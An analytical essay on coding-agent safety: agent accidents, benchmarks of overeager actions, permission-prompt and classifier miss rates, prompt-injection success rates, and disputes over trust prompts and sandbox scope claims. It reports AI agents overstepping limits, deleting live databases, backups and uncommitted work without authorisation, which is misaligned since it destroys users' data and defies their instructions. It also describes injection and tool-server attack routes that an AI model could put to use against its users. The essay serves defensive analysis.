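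In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software and helps people write it, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. cekrem, a developer who blogs about coding agents, says this affected more than 1,200 companies, while *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,200 records. The freeze evidently didn't limit what the agent could do, but a database login without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion.

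Qu and colleagues also mention that an agent in the Cursor code editor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS during a 2026 migration. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too. cekrem describes what appears to be the same incident, in which an agent found a token, used it without checking what it was deleting, and finished in nine seconds.

cekrem's last example is smaller and probably more typical. A Claude Code user lost eight hours of work when the agent discarded uncommitted changes and replaced them with an older copy from the server.

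| Accident | Would a list of destructive commands have stopped it? | Would a write limit around the workspace have stopped it? | What else would have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three home folders, October to December 2025 | Probably | Yes | A backup the agent couldn't reach |
| Family photos, 2026 | Probably | No | Sharing the folder without permission to delete |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Only if the list covered database commands | No | A login that can't delete |
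| PocketOS database, 2026 | Only if the list covered the hosting service | No | A narrower token and a separate backup |
| Eight hours of code | Yes | No | Frequent commits |

The write limit fails in four rows because the agent did the damage inside the workspace or on someone else's server. A maker who builds only a sandbox, expecting it to cover accidents too, would therefore miss a good share of them.

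### How often agents overstep in tests

Researchers call an action overeager when an agent given a harmless task also does something the user never authorised. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four products they tested deleted that file.

The tests covered 500 such scenarios in about 7,500 runs, with the products' approval checks turned off. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The product made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, so using a good model doesn't make up for a poorly designed product.

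The 27.7% rate comes from scenarios that Qu and colleagues kept only if a scripted overeager agent triggered more of the traps than a scripted cautious one. Most everyday tasks contain no such traps, so the rate doesn't estimate the developer's own chance of an accident. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs, but it also designed its scenarios to provoke that behaviour. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only one paper that measures these accidents.

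The most useful finding for operators is that Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the request stated what the user had agreed to. When Qu and colleagues removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. They warn test designers that an agent that follows a written limit hasn't shown that it can infer one. But an operator mainly wants the agent to follow the limit, and can write it in one sentence.

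### What people catch when they approve commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Neither figure measures how many approvals were mistakes. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. That comparison is weak evidence because people have many reasons besides safety to reject a plan.

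In an experiment, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

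The testers, who approved or rejected commands one at a time, caught only 6 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got past both.

People probably performed worse in this artificial setting than they would in their own work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas the developer may read more carefully when a command could touch her photos. Anthropic also published the result when it announced auto mode as the default, so it had a product to promote. The setting is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the early prompts came from the same setting.

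Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. This figure doesn't show how many accidents the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts may help indirectly, since a session with 100 prompts would drop to 16, and the experiment suggests that people read early prompts more carefully than late ones.

### What automatic approval catches

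The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' output, which could include text from a hostile web page, so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs toward blocking. If it decides to block an action, a second stage reasons about the action before making the final decision.

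Anthropic's original evaluation tested this on three sets of actions:

- On 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%.
- It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, compared with 1.8% for the first stage alone.

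The second stage therefore saves users many pointless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through.

The 17% miss rate is about 9 actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

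In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The first group is large, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off.

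Newer figures are somewhat better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project and stricter rules on data, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also regraded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

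Independent researchers got much worse results in November 2026. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three agents maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The automatic approvers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help.

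Much of the gap between 17% and 54% comes from what counts as a miss. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the tools' output contained the rule that the agent broke, so the approvers couldn't enforce it. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the approvers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated.

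Stating the rules is harder in practice than in the test, because Yang and colleagues copied them from the answer key and a real user may forget one. The approvers also didn't always apply the rules they had. In one run, Codex's approver rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and let 16 of them through. Operators can still reduce overstepping by naming the thing they want changed. The agents almost never overstepped when the request named its target, but overstepped in 31% to 75% of the broadest requests.

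Neither a person nor a classifier can catch damage that the command's text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. Before deciding, the paper's own approver gets a short report of what the command does in a sandbox. The approver blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

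### How often prompt injection works

On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Given 100 attempts, an attacker succeeded at least once in 6.0% of cases when the model could reason before acting and in 4.8% when it couldn't, according to Anthropic's system card for the later Opus 4.8.

If each attempt had a chance of exactly 0.1% and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

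1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

The measured figures are lower, but rounding could account for the whole difference, so they don't show that the model gets harder to fool with repetition. A true rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1%, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 5.8%.

Differences between scenarios could also explain it. Suppose that 95% of scenarios are immune and that each attempt in the other 5% has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 4.3% of scenarios, because repeated attempts don't help in the immune ones. The benchmark has just 19 scenarios, so 6% is about one scenario.

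The difference also doesn't show how Opus 4.7 would do against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Anthropic has called the 100 attempts adaptive, but according to its system card, Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that had already worked on several models. In the card, Anthropic calls the benchmark less informative for current models and also reports a harder test, for which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then let it try each one 200 times. Against Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned on, 2.34% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 60% of scenarios.

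If each attempt had independently had a 2.34% chance of success, about 99% of the scenarios would have been broken, so rounding can't be the explanation. The successes must have been concentrated in some of the scenarios. The developer can therefore learn little from an average about her own set-up, which might resist every attempt or fail often.

Newer models resist fixed attacks better. The table gives results for Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, from its Anthropic system card. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time and a series of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, though that test may have used different attacks from those in the table.

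| Test | Model without injection safeguards | With Anthropic's injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Earlier Shade attacker, coding | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger Shade attacker, coding | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
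| Attacks through a browser in Claude Cowork | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The same model fails between 0.1% and 57% of the time, depending on the attacker. Anthropic considers the Shade tests deliberately generous to the attacker, which practised on the same scenarios it was tested on and got 200 attempts at each. A stranger who hides one generic instruction in a public bug report is closer to the attacker in the first row. Someone who studies a popular agent's default settings and keeps trying is closer to the one in the third, and a maker who promises a security boundary has to plan for that kind of attacker.

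All the strong attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier diverts a request. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Operators still get Opus 4.8 as a fallback in normal use, so the higher figure applies to them.

Other companies' models generally did worse on Gray Swan's fixed attacks. The most robust of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, and most of the others failed in 24% to 53%. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat and more often on those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

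Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare whole products in July 2026. Its testers tried 72 attacks 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% with Codex's restrictions off. The testers had tuned the attacks to Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the newer models. A perfect score on 72 scenarios is still statistically consistent with failure in about 4% of similar ones. The tests also didn't cover prompts that users paste in, like the one that worked in 24 of 25 runs of the February exercise.

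### Whether guards make people take more risks

People who feel protected may take more risks, which would cancel part of a guard's benefit. cekrem lets Claude Code run without any confirmation inside Docker's sandbox but says that doing so on the host would be terrifying. Sandboxes are partly meant to allow such unconfirmed runs. Anthropic's usage data shows a similar shift among experienced users, who approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often.

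Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more the operator lets the agent do. Suppose a sandbox prevents 90% of the accidents that would damage files outside the workspace, and the operator then lets the agent run three times as many commands. If each command is as risky as before, her expected losses outside the workspace fall to 30% of their old level. With ten times as many commands, they return to their old level.

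The sandbox doesn't prevent deletions inside the workspace, so three times as many commands would mean about three times the losses there. An operator who turns off the prompts because she has a sandbox has more reason to commit her work often and keep a guard like dcg. These numbers are invented, and neither cekrem's habits nor Anthropic's usage data can provide real ones. Real numbers would require a trial comparing what people lose when they do the same tasks with and without a sandbox.

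### What the incident record leaves out

Accident reports don't show how many people used the same agent safely, so three wiped home folders in three months could mean one user in ten thousand or one in several million. Dramatic losses also get more attention than small ones. The December report got more than 1,500 upvotes on Reddit, but someone who loses an hour of uncommitted work will often redo the work without reporting it.

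Thefts are harder to notice than deletions. The developer would soon notice that her photos were gone, but an SSH key stays where it was after someone copies it. Anthropic warns that once injected text has led an agent to send data out, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call". The malware in the Nx attack posted the stolen data on public pages, where investigators could count it, but a thief who kept the data private would leave much less evidence. Public reports therefore probably understate thefts more than accidents, and neither supporters of the narrowest scope nor their critics can use the shortage of reported thefts to show how common injection is in practice.

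The injection tests measure only how often an attack works once the agent has read it. To turn that into a yearly risk, the developer would also need to know how many hostile texts her agent reads in a year, which might be none, or several a week if she maintains a popular project.

Makers also produce or pay for most of the figures, and they don't all publish the same things. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents and found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI reported them for one, and Google reported none for Gemini 3. A company that publishes a bad result can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

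The tests also change. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put the model's failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0%. Anthropic later added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results, and its newer system card gives 4.8% for the same model.

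## Whether accepting a trust prompt moves a risk out of scope

Injected text does harm only if the model follows it, but a project's settings files can make a coding agent start programs without involving the model. Coding agents therefore show a trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the contents of the folder she has opened. If she says yes and a program that came with the project then copies her SSH key, the agent's maker may say that she accepted this risk. In 2026, Anthropic and two security companies disagreed about how much risk a user accepts by saying yes.

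### What the developer accepts

Teams commit settings to a project so that everyone who downloads it gets the same tools. In Claude Code, these settings can define tool servers, which run outside Claude Code's sandbox with all the developer's permissions. They can also define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, and allow rules, which let the agent take some actions without asking.

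According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules, extra folders and most environment variables until the user trusts the folder. Rules that only restrict the agent apply right away, because they can't give a stranger any access. Claude Code always ignores a few project settings, even in a trusted folder. For example, a project can no longer switch Claude Code into the mode that skips permission prompts.

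When a user accepts Claude Code's trust prompt, Anthropic applies that answer to the whole git repository, except for any other repository nested inside it. If the user starts Claude Code in their home folder, the answer lasts only for that session.

### VS Code's Workspace Trust

Anthropic cites Workspace Trust, a feature of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, as using the same model. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) explains that the editor runs a project's code when building, testing or debugging it, and sometimes when a user only opens the folder. VS Code's developers first added a separate warning for each risky feature, but users then had to answer many slightly different questions, and each new weakness needed another prompt.

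The team next tried a quiet notice that appeared only when a feature needed trust. People ignored it, and many tried to fix an editor they thought they had broken. So VS Code began prompting users once, when they opened a folder, to say whether they trusted its authors. Dias argues that the editor can't detect whether code is malicious, but users usually know whether they wrote it themselves or got it from their company, a friend or a stranger.

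If a user declines to trust a folder, VS Code uses Restricted Mode. The user can still read and edit files, but VS Code disables or limits features that might run the project's code, and agents don't run. New folders now open in this mode by default, with a banner instead of the initial trust prompt, according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*. Zed also starts every project in a restricted mode, because project settings may start servers.

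A developer who only wants to read a stranger's code therefore loses little by refusing, but she has to trust the folder first if she wants an agent to read the code for her.

### Adversa's report

In *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, Utevsky reported that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could all start a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. Each of these command-line agents preselected the accepting answer, so the user only had to press Enter.

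The prompts differed in how much they explained. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI warned about them without a list, and the other two didn't mention them. The prompt in Claude Code 2.1.129 read "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and stated that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that the project's server file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with its servers turned off.

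Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It regards the trust prompt as the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so anyone who accepts the prompt has consented to all of it. On this view, a program crosses the boundary only if it starts before the user answers.

Adversa accepted the boundary Anthropic had set but denied that users were making an informed choice. The word "here" suggests the project folder, but a tool server can read the developer's SSH key and her other projects. Utevsky thinks a reasonable user would assume the question is about the code in the folder, not about giving that code access to everything else.

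Anthropic's position is strongest for someone about to work on the project. She will soon run its tests, which can read her SSH key just as a tool server can. Dias likewise says that contributing to a project means trusting its authors. But Anthropic's position doesn't help someone who opened the project to decide whether to trust it.

Utevsky also found that Claude Code treated two project settings inconsistently. If a project tried to turn off permission prompts, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" selected. If a project approved its own tool servers, it showed no such warning, although those servers start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the extra warning was defence in depth. This may explain the design, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that one click is consent to everything,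 because Anthropic had evidently decided that some settings needed a second question. Anthropic has since stopped projects from turning off the prompts.

### Content that arrives after the click

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a maintainer who told Claude Code months ago to trust her own project. A stranger proposes a change on a branch, a parallel version of the project. She switches to the branch and opens Claude Code to review it. The branch adds a tool server, which Claude Code starts before she types anything.

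Anthropic replied that this was working as designed, because trust in a folder extends to content checked out into it later, including other branches. VS Code doesn't prompt again in that situation either. Immersive Labs agrees that this follows from Anthropic's threat model but considers the threat model mistaken, because a maintainer who trusts her repository hasn't decided to trust every branch that anyone proposes for it.

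Immersive Labs adds that opening an agent can run code, unlike opening a file in an editor. But a trusted folder in VS Code can also run the project's code, for instance by loading a style checker from it, which weakens that contrast and makes Anthropic's precedent a fair one. The precedent shows only that another maker made the same choice, not that users of either product understand it. VS Code's question was also about whether the user trusts the authors, and the maintainer has never met this branch's author.

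By Chen's test, the stranger has gained access, because he could previously only propose changes and can now run a program on the maintainer's laptop. The only reason to say she allowed this is that she accepted the trust prompt, and she did that before his branch existed.

Anthropic's engineers similarly warn that a remotely hosted tool can change after a user approves it, so the original approval may no longer apply. A branch can change a project's tools in much the same way.

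Immersive Labs proposes that when the user grants trust, Claude Code should record a fingerprint of every settings file that can start programs. At each launch, it would compare the files with the record. If one had changed, it would withdraw trust, name the file and ask again. Immersive Labs concedes that an attacker already on the machine could alter the record, and that some users would click straight through the new prompt.

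The first weakness hardly matters here, because a stranger who proposes a change has no access to the record. The second depends on how often Claude Code asks. Suppose the developer switches to a new branch 20 times a week, and one branch in 50 changes such a file. Claude Code would ask her 20 times a week if it asked at every switch, but only once every two and a half weeks if it asked only about changed files. To work well, it would need to remember versions she had already approved, and the record would need to cover any project script that the settings start, as OpenClaw's approvals try to do.

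### Reports that Anthropic treated as flaws

Anthropic has accepted other reports about the same prompt.

| Date | What the report described | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The wording didn't make clear that accepting allowed execution | Changed the wording |
| October 2025 | A project's tool server started before the prompt | Delayed the server until after the prompt |
| March 2026 | A project setting skipped the prompt | Blocked the setting |
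| May 2026 | Tool servers started after a prompt that didn't mention them | Declined |
| August 2026 | A later branch started a tool server in a trusted folder | Declined |

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there before showing the prompt. The engineers fixed all three by making Claude Code wait to read project settings until the user accepts. They now advise other makers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The work isn't finished, since Anthropic's releases of 30 October and 6 November 2026 made two more actions wait until the user accepts.

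These cases fit Anthropic's position, because nobody had consented when the code ran. The September 2025 advisory fits less well. Claude Code then asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025), users may not have realised that a yes let Claude Code execute those files without further confirmation. No code ran before the user answered or bypassed the prompt, so the only flaw was the wording, which received a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

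Anthropic can still distinguish the two cases, because the prompt that Adversa tested did mention executing files. But after the 2025 advisory, Anthropic can't easily argue that a prompt's wording is irrelevant once the user has accepted it. The two companies disagree about how much detail the user needs.

Anthropic also fixed a bug that silently enabled all of a project's tool servers on first run, and Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) lists this among the security fixes. In Adversa's case the servers also started silently, but they were approved in the project's own settings, which the attacker writes if the project is malicious.

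### When a click can transfer responsibility

If the developer knowingly lets a stranger's program run, the stranger gains only what she gave him, and the maker can fairly put the result out of scope. A click is good evidence that she did this if four conditions hold:

1. She knows what she is granting. Otherwise she has agreed to something else.
2. She can judge it. If a safe project and a dangerous one look the same to her, she will give the same answer to both.
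3. She can refuse part of it. If her only alternative is to do without the agent, a yes may show only that she wanted to use it.
4. The agent asks again when the thing she granted changes. Otherwise her old answer covers something she has never seen.

Anthropic already applies the first condition to permission prompts. Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Since 30 October, it has also prevented users from approving a recently blocked action that they can't read in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

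A single prompt that lists everything the project would start, and lets the user leave items out, is a better way to meet these conditions than a separate prompt for every server, hook and rule. It takes less of her attention, and people catch fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grows. VS Code's developers had tried separate warnings and abandoned them.

Even a fully informed yes does nothing to protect the SSH key. It only settles whether the maker should have prevented the theft.

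### A developer, an office worker and a script

The developer now gets a better prompt than the one Adversa tested. According to Anthropic's documentation from the end of October, the prompt lists the allow rules and extra folders the project would grant. Anthropic also says tool servers have their own approval prompt in interactive sessions, so she can reject a server and still use the agent. She can't be sure of seeing that second prompt, because the documentation also refers to approvals committed to the repository, and Immersive Labs reported in August that a server started without a prompt.

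She can judge a list of rules and servers if she takes the time to read it. Only the fourth condition clearly fails, because Claude Code doesn't repeat the trust question when she switches to a stranger's branch. Claude Code treats each repository on the disk separately, so she can get the question back by downloading a second copy of the project for reviewing strangers' changes. A git worktree, which is an extra working folder attached to the same repository, won't work because it inherits the main copy's trust. Dias keeps unfamiliar code in a separate folder for a similar reason.

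Accepting the trust prompt can therefore move the risks of the project she reviewed out of scope, but I would not apply that acceptance to a branch that a stranger proposes months later.

Office workers are less able to judge a trust prompt. Anthropic doesn't expect most users of Claude Cowork to judge shell commands, and they are no better able to judge a hook or an allow rule. A longer list in the prompt wouldn't help them decide. They can often answer VS Code's simpler question about where a folder came from, but a familiar-looking source can mislead them, as it did the employee in the February exercise. The maker can't reasonably treat their acceptance as permission to start programs with full access to their accounts, so it has to provide a limit that still holds after they accept.

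Claude Code never shows the trust prompt in an unattended run, such as a script the developer writes to summarise strangers' proposed changes every night. If she hasn't trusted the folder, Claude Code skips the project's allow rules, which would only let the agent act without asking permission. But it still loads the project's tool servers without asking, even though these are programs that start by themselves. Utevsky points out that the prompt is the only point of consent in Anthropic's threat model, so these runs have no point of consent.

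The developer arguably consented by writing the script. Her consent could cover the project as it stood that day, if she had checked it, but not the strangers' changes that the script is meant to read. Utevsky advises running Claude Code unattended only on branches that someone has already reviewed. Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand what an unattended run may start, and it provides options for ignoring a project's settings and servers, but these help only users who know about them.

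Claude Code is stricter with background sessions, which keep working while the user does something else. If a background session needs trust and no prompt can appear, for instance because a script started it, Claude Code exits with an error. Applying the same default to other unattended runs would break some automated jobs until their owners listed the servers they need, but it would stop a stranger's program from starting without anyone's agreement.

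## How to state the scope honestly

The developer decides how far to rely on her sandbox long before a trust prompt appears, when she turns off permission prompts, lets the agent work overnight or leaves the backup drive plugged in. If the maker's scope statement is vague, she has to guess what those choices could do to her photos and her SSH key, and may learn she was wrong only after losing them.

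### What the statement should contain

A scope statement should cover seven things:

1. What the tool protects. "Your files" is too broad if the agent can delete anything in the workspace.
2. Which sources of harm it covers, such as mistaken commands or a manipulated model.
3. Which sources it excludes, and why. Without a reason, she can't distinguish an attacker whom nobody could stop from a feature that nobody has written yet.
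4. What it assumes about the computer and its owner, such as an up-to-date kernel.
5. What it does with its default settings.
6. What happens when a protection fails, and in particular whether the agent stops or carries on without it.
7. Which bypasses the maker will repair.

The last item turns a description into a promise, as Microsoft's servicing criteria do for Windows.

Makers need to be specific about defaults, because general descriptions can mislead. The code editor Cursor, for example, can run its agent's commands in a sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* says that a sandboxed command can't contact "arbitrary network destinations", but it also lists the nearly 100 domains that these commands can reach by default. They include github.com and gitlab.com, so a manipulated agent might be able to send the developer's SSH key to one of those sites. The agent can also read files outside the workspace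 by default, though Cursor added a narrower setting on 1 October 2026.

### Separating threats from assumptions

Companies already write something similar when they submit products for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for formal security evaluation. Their document, called a security target, sets out what the product should do and under what conditions. Microsoft's *Windows 8, Windows RT Security Target* (2014) is 377 pages long, but it defines the security problem on pages 33 to 36. Those pages have separate sections for threats, the organisation's policies and assumptions about secure use. The objectives that follow are divided between Windows and the environment in which it runs.

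Listing threats and assumptions separately makes it clear that the maker has to counter the threats and the operator has to make the assumptions true. If injected text gets an agent to read a file that the sandbox should have hidden, the maker has failed. If the operator hasn't updated her kernel for two years and an attacker uses an old flaw in it, the maker has kept its promise. A phrase such as "secure when used in a trusted environment" leaves both unsure who was responsible.

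An assumption is fair only if the operator can help make it true. The developer can install updates, and she can make malware on her account less likely, even if she can't rule it out. But she usually can't tell whether a stranger's project is malicious before her agent opens it. A maker that assumes she will open only safe projects has therefore moved a threat into the list of assumptions.

### How published statements compare

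The claude-sandbox project counts a defence as in scope if it closes a route to credentials or to control of the host and still lets Claude do its job. A defence is out of scope if closing the route would break Claude or "exceed what a credential-isolation tool can honestly promise".

They also say who should deal with most of what they exclude. The operator has to check any unusual folders she has mounted in the container, because the installer can warn about them but can't find them all. For limits on which websites Claude can contact, they send readers to Claude Code's own sandbox, and they recommend running both. No tool can protect secrets in the workspace, because Claude has to read it to be useful, so their rule is to keep secrets somewhere else. The main weakness is the vocabulary, because readers have to know what a setuid program or an RFC1918 address is.

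OpenClaw's trust model instead includes a table of nine controls, with a column headed "Common misread" that lists a mistaken belief about each. For instance, a session key decides which conversation a message goes to, but can be mistaken for a login check. Listing these mistakes is a good idea because people often misunderstand controls in predictable ways, and a definition alone may not correct them.

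But the maintainers wrote the table for sorting security reports, and eight of the nine misreadings would lead someone to report something that OpenClaw doesn't consider a flaw. Only the entry on session keys would clearly help an operator who trusts a control too much. An operator would benefit more from an entry on approvals, with the misreading "approvals contain a manipulated model". She would also want a warning that, by default, any agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read every other agent's conversations on the same gateway, including other people's. The maintainers disclose this in a long bullet point above the table, but the related misreading in the table is that this access is a security flaw.

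In the opening paragraph of its current documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic clearly states that the sandbox covers only shell commands, and it names the tools that run outside it. The warning that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" comes much later, after a long troubleshooting section that many readers will skip. The page also includes a short test that other makers could copy, in which the operator confirms that the sandbox is working by asking Claude to run a few harmless commands and comparing the results with a table. Typing the commands herself usually wouldn't test the sandbox, because commands she types normally run outside it. A test like this is more useful than further description because Claude Code can carry on without a sandbox when one fails to start.

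Zed describes its sandbox's limitations under the heading "How much can I trust the sandbox?", which is the question a user would ask. It first admits that sandboxing doesn't remove the risk, since the operating system and Zed's own code may both have bugs. It also separates what its engineers have observed from what they can guarantee. On Windows, they know of a way a command might write outside its limits. They haven't managed to exploit it, but they found no documentation that rules it out, so they promise less on that platform.

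However, Zed describes the attacker its sandbox should withstand only in a subsection about files on Windows drives. A Mac user has no reason to read that subsection, so she would miss the most important point on the page, that the design doesn't assume a well-meaning but careless agent.

The clearest promise to repair flaws comes from the developers of agent-sandbox, a tool for confining coding agents on shared research computing clusters. The tool's *Security Policy* defines a vulnerability as a way past a protection that the sandbox "claims to enforce". The developers promise to acknowledge reports within 72 hours and assess them within a week. They also rate each protection as hard, partial or absent for each of the three mechanisms the tool can use. All three protect SSH keys. None fully stops an agent from using local sockets to get outside the sandbox, and Landlock doesn't stop it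 at all. The tool uses the first mechanism available, so two users may get different protection, and a single sentence about scope would be wrong for one of them.

The policy has a loophole, though. If the makers can't fix a flaw promptly, they will document it as a known limitation, and known limitations are out of scope unless someone finds a way to make them worse. Users need to know about unfixed flaws, but a maker could use this rule to withdraw a promise of protection as soon as someone gets past it. Dating each limitation and noting whether the makers used to promise protection against it would let users see when that had happened.

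### The "fully isolated" claim

In October 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts*. Anthropic wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated, and cannot impact overall user security", and that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys".

The post's description of the sandbox doesn't support this. Commands could still read files outside the project, so only the network limit kept the SSH key on the laptop. Users could approve new sites whenever a command requested one, and an early version of Anthropic's documentation already warned of ways data could get past that limit.

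The sentence about SSH keys is nearly true for a developer who approves no sites and uses no tools outside the sandbox. Even then, "fully isolated" isn't true, because a manipulated agent can still damage the project or leave code there that harms the developer when she runs it later.

Anthropic's wording has since become more careful. A later version of its documentation still claimed that after a successful injection the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure". It also stated flatly that an attacker couldn't send data to his own servers, but much further down the page it listed ways data might get out. The current version drops that claim. Anthropic's guide to choosing an isolated environment now says that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk", and warns that any arrangement with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. In Anthropic's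 account of how it contains Claude, its engineers also write that containment is where "many of the most surprising security failures have occurred".

The announcement still contains the original claim, and people deciding whether to try a feature are probably more likely to read an announcement than a list of limitations. An accurate version would have been barely longer:

> If Claude is manipulated, the commands it runs in the sandbox can't change files outside the folders you allow, and a proxy restricts which sites they can reach. They can still read your SSH key unless you block access to it.

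This version promises less, but it also tells the developer which setting to change.

### Telling an exclusion from an excuse

A maker can exclude an attacker because no tool of its kind could stop him, or because excluding him saves work. Users can ask three questions to tell which it is:

- Could the excluded attacker defeat any tool of this kind?
- Does the product's name or marketing imply that it stops him?
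- Does the maker revise the scope when the evidence changes?

By the first test, a guard that runs in the operator's account can fairly exclude a same-user attacker, and a sandbox that shares the host's kernel can fairly exclude an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw. But an exclusion can be honest even when other tools offer the protection. Agent-sandbox leaves the network open, and its makers explain that agents need a connection to reach their models and that the filtering needed to allow only selected connections is "not yet implemented". A user who knows this can add her own network limit or choose another tool. The exclusion would have been an excuse if the makers had called the protection impossible or told users that an open network was their own responsibility.

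Names and slogans matter because many people read nothing else. The name of dcg, the destructive command guard, describes what the tool does. Claude-sandbox is less well named, since its makers have had to explain in the documentation that it isn't a general-purpose sandbox. Omamori's claim that agents can't disable or bypass its protection is worse, because any exclusion in the small print would contradict it.

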